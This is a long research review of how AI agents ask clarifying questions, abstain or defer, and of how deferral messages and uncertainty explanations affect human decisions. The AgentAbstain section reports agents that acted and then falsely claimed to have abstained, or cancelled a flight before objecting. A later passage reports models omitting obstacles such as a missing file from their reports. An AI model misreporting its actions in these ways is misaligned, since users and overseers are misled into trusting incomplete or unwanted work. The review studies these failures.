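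Better F1 scores also didn't lead to more completed tasks. Across all models and five benchmarks, three of which had no deliberately removed details, average success fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with two ratings. On the two benchmarks with missing details, where asking should help most, it rose from 10.0% to 10.3% in the shop and fell from 41.2% to 37.3% in the household. DeepSeek caused the household decline, dropping from 54.0% to 22.9%, while the average of the other four models rose from 38.0% to 40.9%.

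Matsnev attributes the overall decline to "capability dilution". In many of the runs that failed only with two ratings, the agent had reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and very little about what to do. GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on tasks from simulated websites but barely changed in the ordinary household simulation. The overall difference of 1.6 points could be due to chance, since each method had at most 2,500 runs, but the experiment gives no evidence that identifying incomplete requests improved the average result.

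The confidence ratings were also unreliable. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate with every method on every benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Lin and colleagues tested four models in runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

No single threshold suited all models either. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household setting increased DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. A developer who changed models would have to choose the threshold again, as with the deferral thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied.

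### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model may be able to identify the cause of uncertainty and still not act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from a standard data set. Human annotators had labelled 575 of the questions ambiguous, such as "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers for the United States and Britain.

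When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the same questions, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

The contrast overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity, because most also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would correctly identify all 575 ambiguous ones. Still, the models hardly ever acted on their own judgments. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers people find helpful and gives models little reason to express doubt.

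Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate but made clarifying questions even rarer. The passages didn't generally help models recognise ambiguous questions, and some models did worse. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat supporting text as a sign that the question has an answer. If so, a search could hide an ambiguity that only the user can resolve. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may be different now.

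Training can make a model more selective about when it asks for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used questions about financial tables, such as a request for a company's operating loss when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. They first tried prompting Qwen2.5 7B, which never asked under one prompt and always asked under another. When the prompt let the model choose, it asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, so its choices were worse than random.

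The researchers then trained the model with two rewards. The first, for when to ask, gave the model 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and deducted 0.3 for failing to do so or for asking about a clear one. The second, for how to ask, measured how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigned to the correct answer. After training, the model asked about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Its answers also improved, with their score for overlap with the correct answer rising from 0.48 to 0.80.

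The model learned different skills from the two rewards. It missed many more ambiguous questions without the reward for when to ask, and its answers after a clarification were worse without the reward for how to ask. A system that recognizes that a detail is missing still needs to ask a question that will obtain it.

Even the trained model would interrupt users unnecessarily. Only about 16% of the questions in this data set were ambiguous, so at the rates above, about 60% of the model's clarifying questions would concern requests that were already clear. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful an interruption is compared with a wrong answer.

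### Choosing a question by expected information gain

When several details are missing, a system can choose the question with the greatest expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. For a goal G, a question Q and possible answers a,

gain(Q) = H(G) − Σ P(a | Q) H(G | Q, a)

where H is entropy. The sum is the uncertainty that remains after each answer, averaged by how likely the answer is.

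Suppose a doctor asks an agent to book "a follow-up scan", and a CT scan and an X-ray are equally likely. The uncertainty about the goal, H(G), is 1 bit. The agent could ask which of four radiographers took the last scan. If all four are equally likely, this detail has an entropy of 2 bits, more than any other detail. But if the radiographer's identity is unrelated to which scan the doctor wants, the answer leaves H(G) at 1 bit, so the information gain is zero.

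The agent could instead ask whether the doctor suspects a blood clot. If yes and no are equally likely, this detail has an entropy of only 1 bit. Suppose a yes makes a CT scan 90% likely and a no makes an X-ray 90% likely. Either answer then reduces the uncertainty about which test to order from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. An agent that asked about the most uncertain detail would choose the wrong question.

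The gain also depends on who answers. If the agent asked the patient about the clot, and patients were right only 75% of the time, an answer of yes would raise the probability of a CT scan to 70%. The gain would fall to 0.12 bits. An explanation that names the missing detail doesn't show whether the person being asked can supply it.

A question can have a positive expected information gain without changing what the agent does. Suppose the probability that a CT scan is the right booking is 70%, and an answer would either raise it to 90% or lower it to 55%. The expected gain is about 0.11 bits, but the agent would book the CT scan either way, so the question isn't worth asking if that booking is the only decision.

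Computing the expected gain exactly is impractical when users can want almost anything and answer in their own words. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small language model, Qwen3 1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of an agent. They knew the user's real goal during training, and rewarded each question by how much the exchange raised the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of that goal. If the average rose from −1.2 to −1.0, the reward was 0.2. Asking nothing earned zero, so training did not favor questions that would only add distracting text.

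A second language model played the user. Deng and colleagues had to make it reveal a detail only in reply to a specific question, because a simulated user that gave details more freely would have rewarded vague questions too.

Five different agents attempted 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks with the trained model's help. Their average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with an average of 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model several times larger asked 2.6 questions per task, and average success with its help was only 23.0%.

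One agent succeeded on 17.3% of airline tasks when trained with the information reward, but on only 8.0% when that reward was replaced with another model's judgment of how good each question was. The success rate without any questions was 14.3%. A question that seems good may not obtain any useful information.

When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or declined. They suggest that long exchanges distract the agent from the details it needs.

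The same agent, Qwen3 8B, had a success rate of 15.4% with the vague request and 18.0% when it received the user's full intentions from the start. Most of its failures must therefore have had causes other than the vague request, and clarifying questions that only completed the request could not have prevented them. A system can correctly identify a missing detail, obtain it, and still fail because the agent can't do the task.

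### Stopping for different reasons

For some problems, a system should stop instead of asking. *AgentAbstain* tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with a sound version and a version with a single flaw, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. An agent passed a pair only if it carried out the sound version and either refused or asked for clarification on the flawed one. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that chose at random could not average more than 25%.

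The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The models carried out 80.6% of the sound tasks but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of the flawed ones. Models that were better at completing tasks were not noticeably better at stopping. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The kind of flaw made a large difference. These are the average pass rates for four of the eight kinds:

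| Flaw | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
| The agent lacks a suitable tool | 67% |
| A tool fails during the task | 56% |
| The request lacks a detail | 51% |
| Two sources of evidence conflict | 28% |

Agents thus did worst with conflicting evidence, the cause of uncertainty that the fact-checking CLUE tries to explain. In one example, a file's own data dated a document to 2024 but an official registry dated it to 2025, and some agents wrote the briefing anyway. Agents completed the sound versions of such tasks far more often, so their difficulty was not with the underlying work.

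An explanation of the uncertainty might prompt an agent to stop, but noticing the flaw is often not enough. In 74% of the failures involving flaws that appear only during a task, the agent had already received the evidence from a tool but continued. The benchmark supports the idea that agents handle some causes of uncertainty better than others. It doesn't test whether agents match the action to the cause, because it accepts either a refusal or a clarifying question for every flaw.

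How an agent stops determines what the user can do next. On the flawed tasks, agents took no harmful action but also failed to refuse or ask in 17.8% of runs. In another 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting. In 2.6%, they carried out the action and then claimed to have abstained. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory, so their correct explanation came too late to save the original reservation.

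Newer models can also leave out why their work stalled. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A user who doesn't know the file is missing can't supply it, and may take the result as complete. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

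Obstacles like this are easier to check than a model's account of its own uncertainty. The record of tool calls shows whether the agent looked for a file and failed to find it, so a developer can compare that record with the agent's final report.

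## What to tell a person who receives a deferred case

A system that follows the learning-to-defer rule needs an estimate of how often people would get each case wrong. Developers usually take this estimate from labels that people produced without AI. The estimate will be wrong if people decide differently once they know an AI has passed them the case.

Suppose a model has a 0.30 chance of error on a scan, a radiologist's old records suggest that hers is 0.20, and asking her adds 0.05 to the expected loss. Deferring has an expected loss of 0.25, so the system defers. If the message that comes with the scan misleads her and raises her chance of error to 0.28, the expected loss from deferring rises to 0.33, and the system should have kept the case. If the message makes her more careful instead, the system will defer too rarely.

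### Four messages about the same images

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested how such messages affect accuracy. Participants had to decide whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten show no animal, because wind or heat set off the camera.

Their AI gives each photograph a score from 0 to 1. To choose which range of scores to defer, the researchers used labels from volunteers who had worked without the AI. On these data, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%, while choosing perfectly between the two for each image would have given the right answer 99.4% of the time. The researchers decided to defer about 1% of images, which they estimated would cut the human work on a month's photographs from 302 hours to about three.

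They then recruited 198 people online, who each judged 80 deferred images, 20 with each of four messages. None of them knew that the AI had deferred all 80.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral status only | 61.9% |
| AI's prediction only | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that the researchers report. Accuracy averaged 60.4% when people saw the deferral status and 57.4% when they did not. It averaged 57.8% when they saw the prediction and 60.2% when they did not. The best message was therefore the deferral status alone, and adding the prediction removed most of the benefit.

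Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral status made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people took. All four results are far below the volunteers' 96.1%. The participants had only brief training and the images were unusually hard, so people's average accuracy on all cases poorly predicts their accuracy on deferred ones.

### Why the prediction misled people

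The researchers chose the 80 images so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. On the images the AI got wrong, people averaged 41.9% accuracy when they saw its prediction alone and 50.6%, which is about chance, with the other three messages. Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on the images the AI got wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points on the images it got right.

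Bondi and colleagues attribute people's apparently greater trust in the AI when it was wrong to people and the AI tending to make mistakes on the same images. Without any message, people agreed with the AI 69.6% of the time when it was right and 44.9% of the time when it was wrong. Counting every answer that disagreed with the AI, a correct prediction could therefore improve only about 30% of answers, while an incorrect one could change about 55%.

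Suppose that 16% of the people who disagree with the prediction switch to it after seeing it, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy would then rise by 4.9 points where the AI is right and fall by 8.8 where it is wrong, which is very close to the actual result. People could be equally likely to accept good and bad advice and still be less accurate after receiving it. They also followed the prediction more when they were unsure of their own answer, as people often are with deferred cases.

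The size of the harm depends on how often the AI is right. The AI was right on 57.7% of the 1,297 test images that the system would have deferred. If the prediction had the same effects on those images, it would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 in the balanced sample. It would help if the AI were right on more than 63% of deferred images.

The researchers doubt that these results will hold for other data, other uses of AI or more expert users. When two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs took the same test, the deferral status helped both, but the messages combined slightly differently.

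### When announcing the deferral does not help

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) found no clear benefit from telling people about the deferral. The 196 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and boats. The AI had learned from earlier human labels which images people classify well, and it gave participants the images it predicted a person would classify better than it could.

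People who knew that the AI had chosen their images were right 84.5% of the time. Those who received images chosen in the same way but didn't know it were right 83.7% of the time, and those who received randomly chosen images were right 67.1% of the time. The gain came from the choice of images. The AI would have got only 60% of the deferred images right. The human-AI team's accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone.

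This does not contradict the Serengeti result. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference between the first two is uncertain by about four points either way, so a benefit of 3.5 points remains possible. Also, deferral was a sign of a hard image in the Serengeti experiment, whereas here it was a sign of an image that suited people. A recipient who is told only that "the AI deferred" cannot know which of these is true.

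In medicine, a bare deferral message can change the kind of mistake people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The AI scored each condition separately.

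Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's scores. For the other group, the researchers replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". They used the known diagnoses to identify the wrong scores and hid all of them. They also hid a few correct scores, which made up 11% of those hidden. The table covers only the decisions for which this group saw the message.

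| | No AI | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed the treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment but didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment, which may do more harm in these patients. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference between the first column and the other two. The comparison between those two is sounder because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random.

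Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had all confirmed that it did not. Another possibility is that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, though the study was too small to establish that difference.

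Giving a reason might prevent the first misunderstanding. "Fluid on this film could come from heart failure or pneumonia" is harder to mistake for "no heart failure" than a deferral without a reason. But the clinicians received no reasons, so this is a guess.

### Reasons that give away the prediction

The other two experiments didn't give people a reason for the AI's doubt either, so they don't show whether explaining uncertainty helps or harms. But if a prediction can mislead people, an explanation that reveals the prediction could mislead them too.

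An explanation of why the AI is uncertain can also reveal which answer it leans towards. For a Serengeti photograph, "a shape in the grass looks like a gazelle, but it is partly hidden" shows that the AI leans towards an animal, while "tall grass covers the lower half of the image" gives no hint of its answer. Counterfactual explanations are especially likely to reveal the prediction. If a doctor reads that the software would have diagnosed pneumonia had the patient's temperature been 39 °C instead of 38 °C, they may conclude that it nearly diagnosed pneumonia. Even a heat map could lead someone to see an animal in a highlighted patch of empty grass.

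*Task Delegation from AI to Humans* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing explanations. Participants received tasks from an AI along with information about its function, its advantages, or neither. Information about its function improved accuracy, while information about its advantages led people to complete more tasks. However, information about an AI's function doesn't explain why it is unsure about a particular case.

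A direct test would randomly assign people to receive deferred cases with one of these messages:

1. The deferral status alone.
2. The deferral status and an uncertainty score.
3. The deferral status, the score and an explanation that does not reveal the prediction.
4. The same as message 3, but with an explanation taken from a different case.
5. The same as message 3, with the AI's prediction added.

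If people did better with message 3 than with message 2, the explanation would have helped beyond the score alone, as the fifth premise requires. The mismatched explanations would show whether the content mattered or whether any extra text made people look more carefully. The last message would measure the harm from the prediction.

The researchers would first have to check that the explanations hide the prediction. They could show other people the explanations without the cases and ask what the AI had predicted. If these people guessed better than chance, the explanations would be revealing the prediction. The test should also use deferred cases in their natural proportions, because a sample in which the AI is wrong unusually often would exaggerate the harm.

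### How people do on cases that models find hard

Even a perfect message helps only if the person can decide the case. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, studied people with legal or administrative training who checked claims about non-disclosure agreements. The agreement could support a claim, contradict it or not mention it. A language model got 237 of 2,091 test claims (11.3%) wrong.

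The researchers gave 43 people claims that the model had misclassified and collected 73 answers. They warned participants that the AI was probably wrong and showed them its prediction, along with either the words that had most influenced it or similar training examples. The participants' F1 score was 34.2%. Someone who believed the warning and chose at random between the other two answers would have been right about half the time.

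The researchers then calculated how a team would do if the system deferred exactly the claims that the model gets wrong:

88.7% × 100% + 11.3% × 34.2% = 92.6%

This is a rough figure, because it combines accuracy with an F1 score and applies 73 answers to 237 claims. It would still be considerably better than the model's 88.7%. People would need about 14 hours for the deferred claims instead of 123 for all of them, but they would get most of the deferred claims wrong.

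Some of these failures were probably due to mistakes in the test data. One researcher rechecked 29 answers and changed the correct label for 11. The participants' score on those 29 rose from 34.9% to 79.4%, and the model's from zero to 27.3%. The researcher changed a label only after agreeing with a participant's reasoning, so the check could only favour the participants. Their real score is probably between 34.9% and 79.4%. Deferred cases are likely to include many with doubtful labels, which makes it hard to measure how well people handle them.

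Participants said that the explanations affected their decisions slightly to moderately. The highlighted words often helped them find the relevant clause, although the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore recommend telling people that the AI may have found the right evidence but misread it. These were prediction explanations. No group worked on the same claims without them, so the experiment cannot show whether they improved accuracy.

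Deferral is also far from perfect. The best system the researchers built to detect the model's mistakes caught only 30% of them, and two of the systems caught fewer mistakes when they were also given the highlighted words.

How much people can help an unsure model depends on what they know. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) calculated the accuracy that would result if people handled only the images on which a classifier had low confidence. Averaged over four classifiers, accuracy rose from 85.8% to 87.9% on everyday objects, but only from 86.78% to 86.80% on bird species, in which the participants were not experts.

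They saw the classifier's label and its confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. The results below cover only the one classifier that came without explanations, and only images on which its confidence was below 50%.

| | Everyday objects | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 543 | 234 |
| Trials in which the label was wrong | 90% | 92% |
| People's accuracy | 84% | 65% |

The labels were wrong so often partly because the researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong labels across the whole study. Someone who rejected every label in these trials would have scored 90% and 92% on the two kinds of image, better than people did on either. People could see that confidence was low, but evidently didn't realize how often labels with such low confidence were wrong. Telling them that error rate might have helped more than the confidence percentage did.

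The study also counts a person as correct for rejecting a wrong label, even though nobody then names the right species. The figures therefore overstate how useful this team would be to a conservation project that needs to know the species.

Three of the classifiers also showed training images to justify their labels. For bird images, one of them marked the matching parts, and its users rejected 53% of its wrong labels, compared with 41% for the classifier without explanations. They also rejected more of its correct labels, 14% compared with 10%. Each group judged a different classifier's labels, so the explanations may not be the only cause of these differences.

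### Teaching people with examples

People can also learn in advance where an AI is weak, instead of receiving a reason with each case. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) studies this for deferral in the opposite direction, where a person can let the AI answer a question.

Their method assumes that people remember the examples they have studied, apply each one's lesson to similar cases, and otherwise fall back on their earlier habits. An algorithm chooses the examples one at a time. At each step, it picks the combination of an example and the range of similar cases its lesson should cover that would most reduce the team's errors. If people learn this way and every lesson holds throughout its range, the chosen set reduces errors by at least 63% as much as the best possible set of the same size.

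In the experiment, people answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The teaching had four steps for each of nine examples:

1. The person answers the question or lets the AI answer it.
2. The person sees the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. The person sees two further questions that mark where the lesson stops applying, and a list of typical words for the topic.
4. The person writes down a rule, such as "the AI is good at questions about soccer".

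Fifty people then answered 15 new questions with their rules beside them. They could let the AI answer but could not see its answer first. Another 50 had no teaching but did see the AI's answer before deciding. These are the F1 scores:

| | With teaching | Without teaching |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2% | 57.6% |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6% | 57.6% |
| Questions people left to the AI | 50.7% | 57.8% |

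Teaching helped people recognise when to answer for themselves, but not when to rely on the AI. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the untaught group sometimes pressed the AI's button because the AI's answer matched their own, which would have raised their score on those questions. The taught group did about as well overall with less information.

Only 25 of the 50 taught participants worked out the right rules. Those 25 scored 62.8% overall, and the other 25 scored 53.5%. Some of that gap may be because careful people write better rules and also answer more questions correctly. With an older way of choosing and presenting examples, only 14 of 50 people worked out the right rules.

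The AI was also unusually easy to learn about, because it was a simulation that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The researchers had first examined a leading real model but found only a few small areas where it tended to fail. This kind of teaching requires weaknesses that people can name, and a strong model may have few of them.

People seem to find it difficult to decide what to hand over, even when they try to follow a strategy. In the experiments in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, teams did better than the AI alone when the AI passed cases to people, but not when people passed cases to the AI. In *Enhancing AI Use*, showing people the AI's certainty before they decided, or telling them afterwards whether it had been right, either made no difference to the team's performance or lowered it. People who received both could learn how often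 the AI was right at each level of certainty, and they delegated more.

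## Whether reasons for doubt improve decisions to accept or check

A person who sees an AI's answer can accept it, which is the easiest option and one that someone who receives a deferred case doesn't have. An explanation of the model's uncertainty is useful here only if people understand it and then decide better than they would with the score alone.

A fall in over-reliance isn't enough to show that reasons for doubt improve these decisions. Suppose a radiologist accepts 80 of an AI's 100 correct readings and 50 of its 100 wrong ones. When the AI gives reasons for doubt, she accepts 60 and 30. That is 20 fewer wrong readings, but the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points, so she has become more cautious without getting better at telling correct readings from wrong ones. A general warning that AI makes mistakes might have had the same effect, so only a wider gap would show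 that the reasons themselves helped her. She checks 40 more readings to avoid 20 errors, so the extra caution is still worthwhile if avoiding one error is worth more than the effort of two checks.

### The fact-checking experiment

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested uncertainty explanations on 208 people recruited online. Each person saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics", with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. They could open the two documents the AI had used. They had five minutes to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research".

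The three groups differed only in the text below the verdict:

- **Uncertainty explanation (70 people).** Fact-checking CLUE produced a list of agreements and conflicts in the evidence that raised or lowered the AI's certainty.
- **Verdict explanation (69 people).** This was a prediction explanation, which justified the verdict from the same documents.
- **No explanation (69 people).** One sentence repeated the verdict and the certainty.

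The third group also saw the certainty score, so the experiment compares each explanation with the score alone. Le and colleagues' trials of counterfactuals did not make this comparison.

The AI was right about four claims and wrong about four.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct advice | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong advice | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
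| Gap, in points | 39.3 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Helpfulness of the text (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Trust in the AI (10 to 50) | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's advice, or on how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong. The gap between how often people used correct and wrong advice was widest with uncertainty explanations, but only two points wider than with no explanation. People given uncertainty explanations used wrong advice in 90 of 280 decisions, compared with 98 of 276 for people given no explanation.

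Assuming the decisions are independent, the two-point difference is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The experiment therefore rules out a very large benefit, but not a smaller useful one or some harm. Only four verdicts were wrong, so a different choice of claims might also have changed the result.

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the repeated verdict. Their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decisions did not differ significantly between groups. Sun's thesis reprints the experiment and labels the trust questionnaire "subjective reliance". Responses to it reflect general attitudes, such as whether one would feel comfortable acting on the AI's information, so it doesn't measure whether people relied on the correct verdicts.

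### Why the explanations made so little difference

This experiment is a poor test of the simplest reading of its results, that reasons add nothing to a score, because its scores did not indicate whether the AI was right. The AI's certainty was 76%, 67%, 35% and 31% for the correct verdicts, and 73%, 78%, 29% and 49% for the wrong ones. Someone who accepted every verdict above 50% would have decided correctly on four of the eight claims, the number expected from tossing a coin.

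Warren and colleagues balanced the certainty to separate its effect from that of correctness. People without explanations still had a gap of 37 points, which must have come from the documents or their own knowledge. In effect, the experiment compared documents plus explanations with documents alone.

The score may also have confused people. The AI chose between three labels (true, false and not enough information), so its most likely label had a probability of at least 33%. Two of the scores were lower, presumably because they were calculated by rescaling the entropy. The instructions described a low score as low confidence that the verdict was correct, so someone who took "False, with 31% certainty" literally might have concluded that the AI thought the claim was probably true.

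There is better support for the idea that access to the documents masked any effect of the explanations. Nearly everyone in the group without explanations who described their approach mentioned using the documents, and this group opened all of them much more often. In a pilot that asked whether each claim was true, participants had also concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit.

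The explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since the groups that saw them did about as well while opening fewer documents. This could help where evidence is long or expensive to obtain, but the researchers don't report how long each group took, and reading the explanations also takes time. In earlier studies they cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to an AI's sources. Explanations could help or mislead people more in such settings, because fewer people would check them against the evidence.

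A third possibility is that these particular explanations were poor. One participant called some of them "very contradictory and confused", and the study materials support this. In one example, the AI's verdict was "false" for the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. One document had a headline beginning "No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate'". The explanation first cites this headline as a reason to be more certain of the verdict. It then quotes a phrase from the middle of the same headline, without the "No", as a reason to be less certain.

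In three of the eight cases, the reasons all point the opposite way from the score. The AI was only 35% certain that a scone can contain a third of a person's daily calories, but all three reasons support greater certainty. It was 73% certain about the tea bags and 78% certain about a claim on woodland in Northern Ireland, but every reason in these two cases supports doubt. These explanations are unfaithful because they don't account for the score.

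Yet the explanations did contain information about whether the verdicts were right. The four correct verdicts had 3, 1, 3 and 1 supporting reasons out of three, while the four wrong ones had 0, 0, 0 and 1. Accepting a verdict only if at least one reason supported it would have led to the right decision on seven of the eight claims. This rule is easy to find in hindsight and might not work on other claims. Still, the explanations gave readers information that the score didn't, and those readers did hardly any better than people without it.

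The documents may explain this too. In the tea bag case, the uncertainty explanation quotes the words "Yes, but not all tea bags", which refute the claim, but anyone who opened the document could read them there. Poor writing could have added to the problem, because readers had to work through phrases such as "reducing the certainty that the claim is False" to find out whether each reason supported or undermined the claim.

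To test these readings separately, researchers would need a score that is usually higher for correct verdicts, and they would need to let only half the participants open the documents. If explanations widened the gap only for participants who couldn't open the documents, access to the documents had probably hidden the explanations' effect. If explanations made no difference for either group, the researchers could try explanations that had first passed a faithfulness test. If those also made no difference, that would be much stronger evidence that reasons add nothing to a score.

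### Explanations and over-reliance

The concern that explanations make people accept wrong answers comes mainly from research on prediction explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out a weakness in the earlier evidence that explanations help. In the studies they reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often raised their accuracy. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone, at 87%.

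Bansal and colleagues gave 1,626 people an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights of the words behind the answer were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, no explanation made people significantly more accurate than showing them only the answer and confidence.

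The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and may have learned to rely on it less.

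One of the formats came close to giving reasons for doubt. When the AI's confidence was below its median, the system also highlighted the words that favoured the other answer. People then agreed with the AI less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

The study's examples show why this is difficult. For each kind of review, the AI was below its median confidence on 25 of 50 examples. These included seven of its eight mistakes, but the other 18 answers were right. Someone who rejected all 25 answers would correct seven errors and introduce 18 new ones. The confidence score already identified these 25, so the reasons could help only by distinguishing the seven wrong answers from the 18 right ones. Explanations chosen by one of the researchers didn't significantly improve the results either, so poor explanations from the AI were probably not the only obstacle.

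*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) finds a similar pattern. It tested an AI that was right 75% of the time and could give separate advice for each type of input, so people could see when the inputs pointed to different answers. It measured appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice.

| What people saw | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|
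| Overall advice | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and advice for each input | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and explanations | 63.9% |
| All three | 66.9% |

The gain came from people following the AI more often, not because they got better at telling its good advice from its bad. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%, more than any group did. If the AI had been right less than half the time, the same increase in agreement would have lowered the score.

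*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis covering many tasks, also found that people did better with an AI and its explanations than with no help, but that the explanations added only a small gain over the AI's output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average may be too high. The type of explanation made no significant difference. These results concern explainable AI in general, and an explanation that gives reasons against an answer might work differently from one that defends it.

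Showing people a model's uncertainty can move them towards its estimate. In an experiment in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020), 95 people estimated apartment rents, saw a model's estimate, and could then revise their own. Some also saw a curve showing the probability the model assigned to each rent. Curves of every shape tested (narrow, wide, lopsided and two-peaked) brought people's estimates closer to the model's, although one would expect a wide curve to make people rely on the model less. The researchers treated the model's estimate as the true rent, so the experiment can't show whether people were right to move towards it.

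### Better understanding without better decisions

*Why not both?* separates understanding from decisions more clearly than most studies. Papantonis and Belle (2025) asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. They answered once alone and again after seeing the output of a model that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's prediction, a second also saw its confidence, and a third also saw its past success rates for each income group. The fourth saw all of this plus charts of how much each detail had influenced the prediction.

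The three groups that saw the model's confidence gave final answers that were significantly more accurate than the model's, but the prediction-only group did not. Information beyond the confidence score brought no further improvement, so the researchers conclude that uncertainty scores are enough to raise accuracy. This evidence is indirect, because they compared each group with the model instead of with the other groups. The prediction-only group improved the most on its first answers, while the two groups with the most information gave more accurate first answers.

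Explanations had much clearer effects on understanding. In a final test, 64% of the people who had seen the charts could identify the feature that mattered most for a given person, and nobody in the other groups could. The people who had seen the charts were also better at predicting the model's output and at saying which changes would reverse it. But the groups did not differ significantly at judging whether a given prediction was correct, which is the ability a person needs when deciding whether to accept an answer.

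The explanations may have done harm in one situation, when the participant and the model were both confident. Accuracy then fell slightly after participants saw the model's output, though the drop was significant only in the group with charts. Papantonis and Belle suggest that mild over-reliance was the cause. Trust rose with the model's confidence, by 12% in the group with charts and 10% in the group that saw only the confidence score.

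People's ratings of how well they understood the model were a poor predictor of their performance. The group with charts gave higher ratings than the two other groups that saw the model's confidence, but not significantly higher than the prediction-only group, which had the least information. People who see no sign of doubt may assume that the model reasons as they do.

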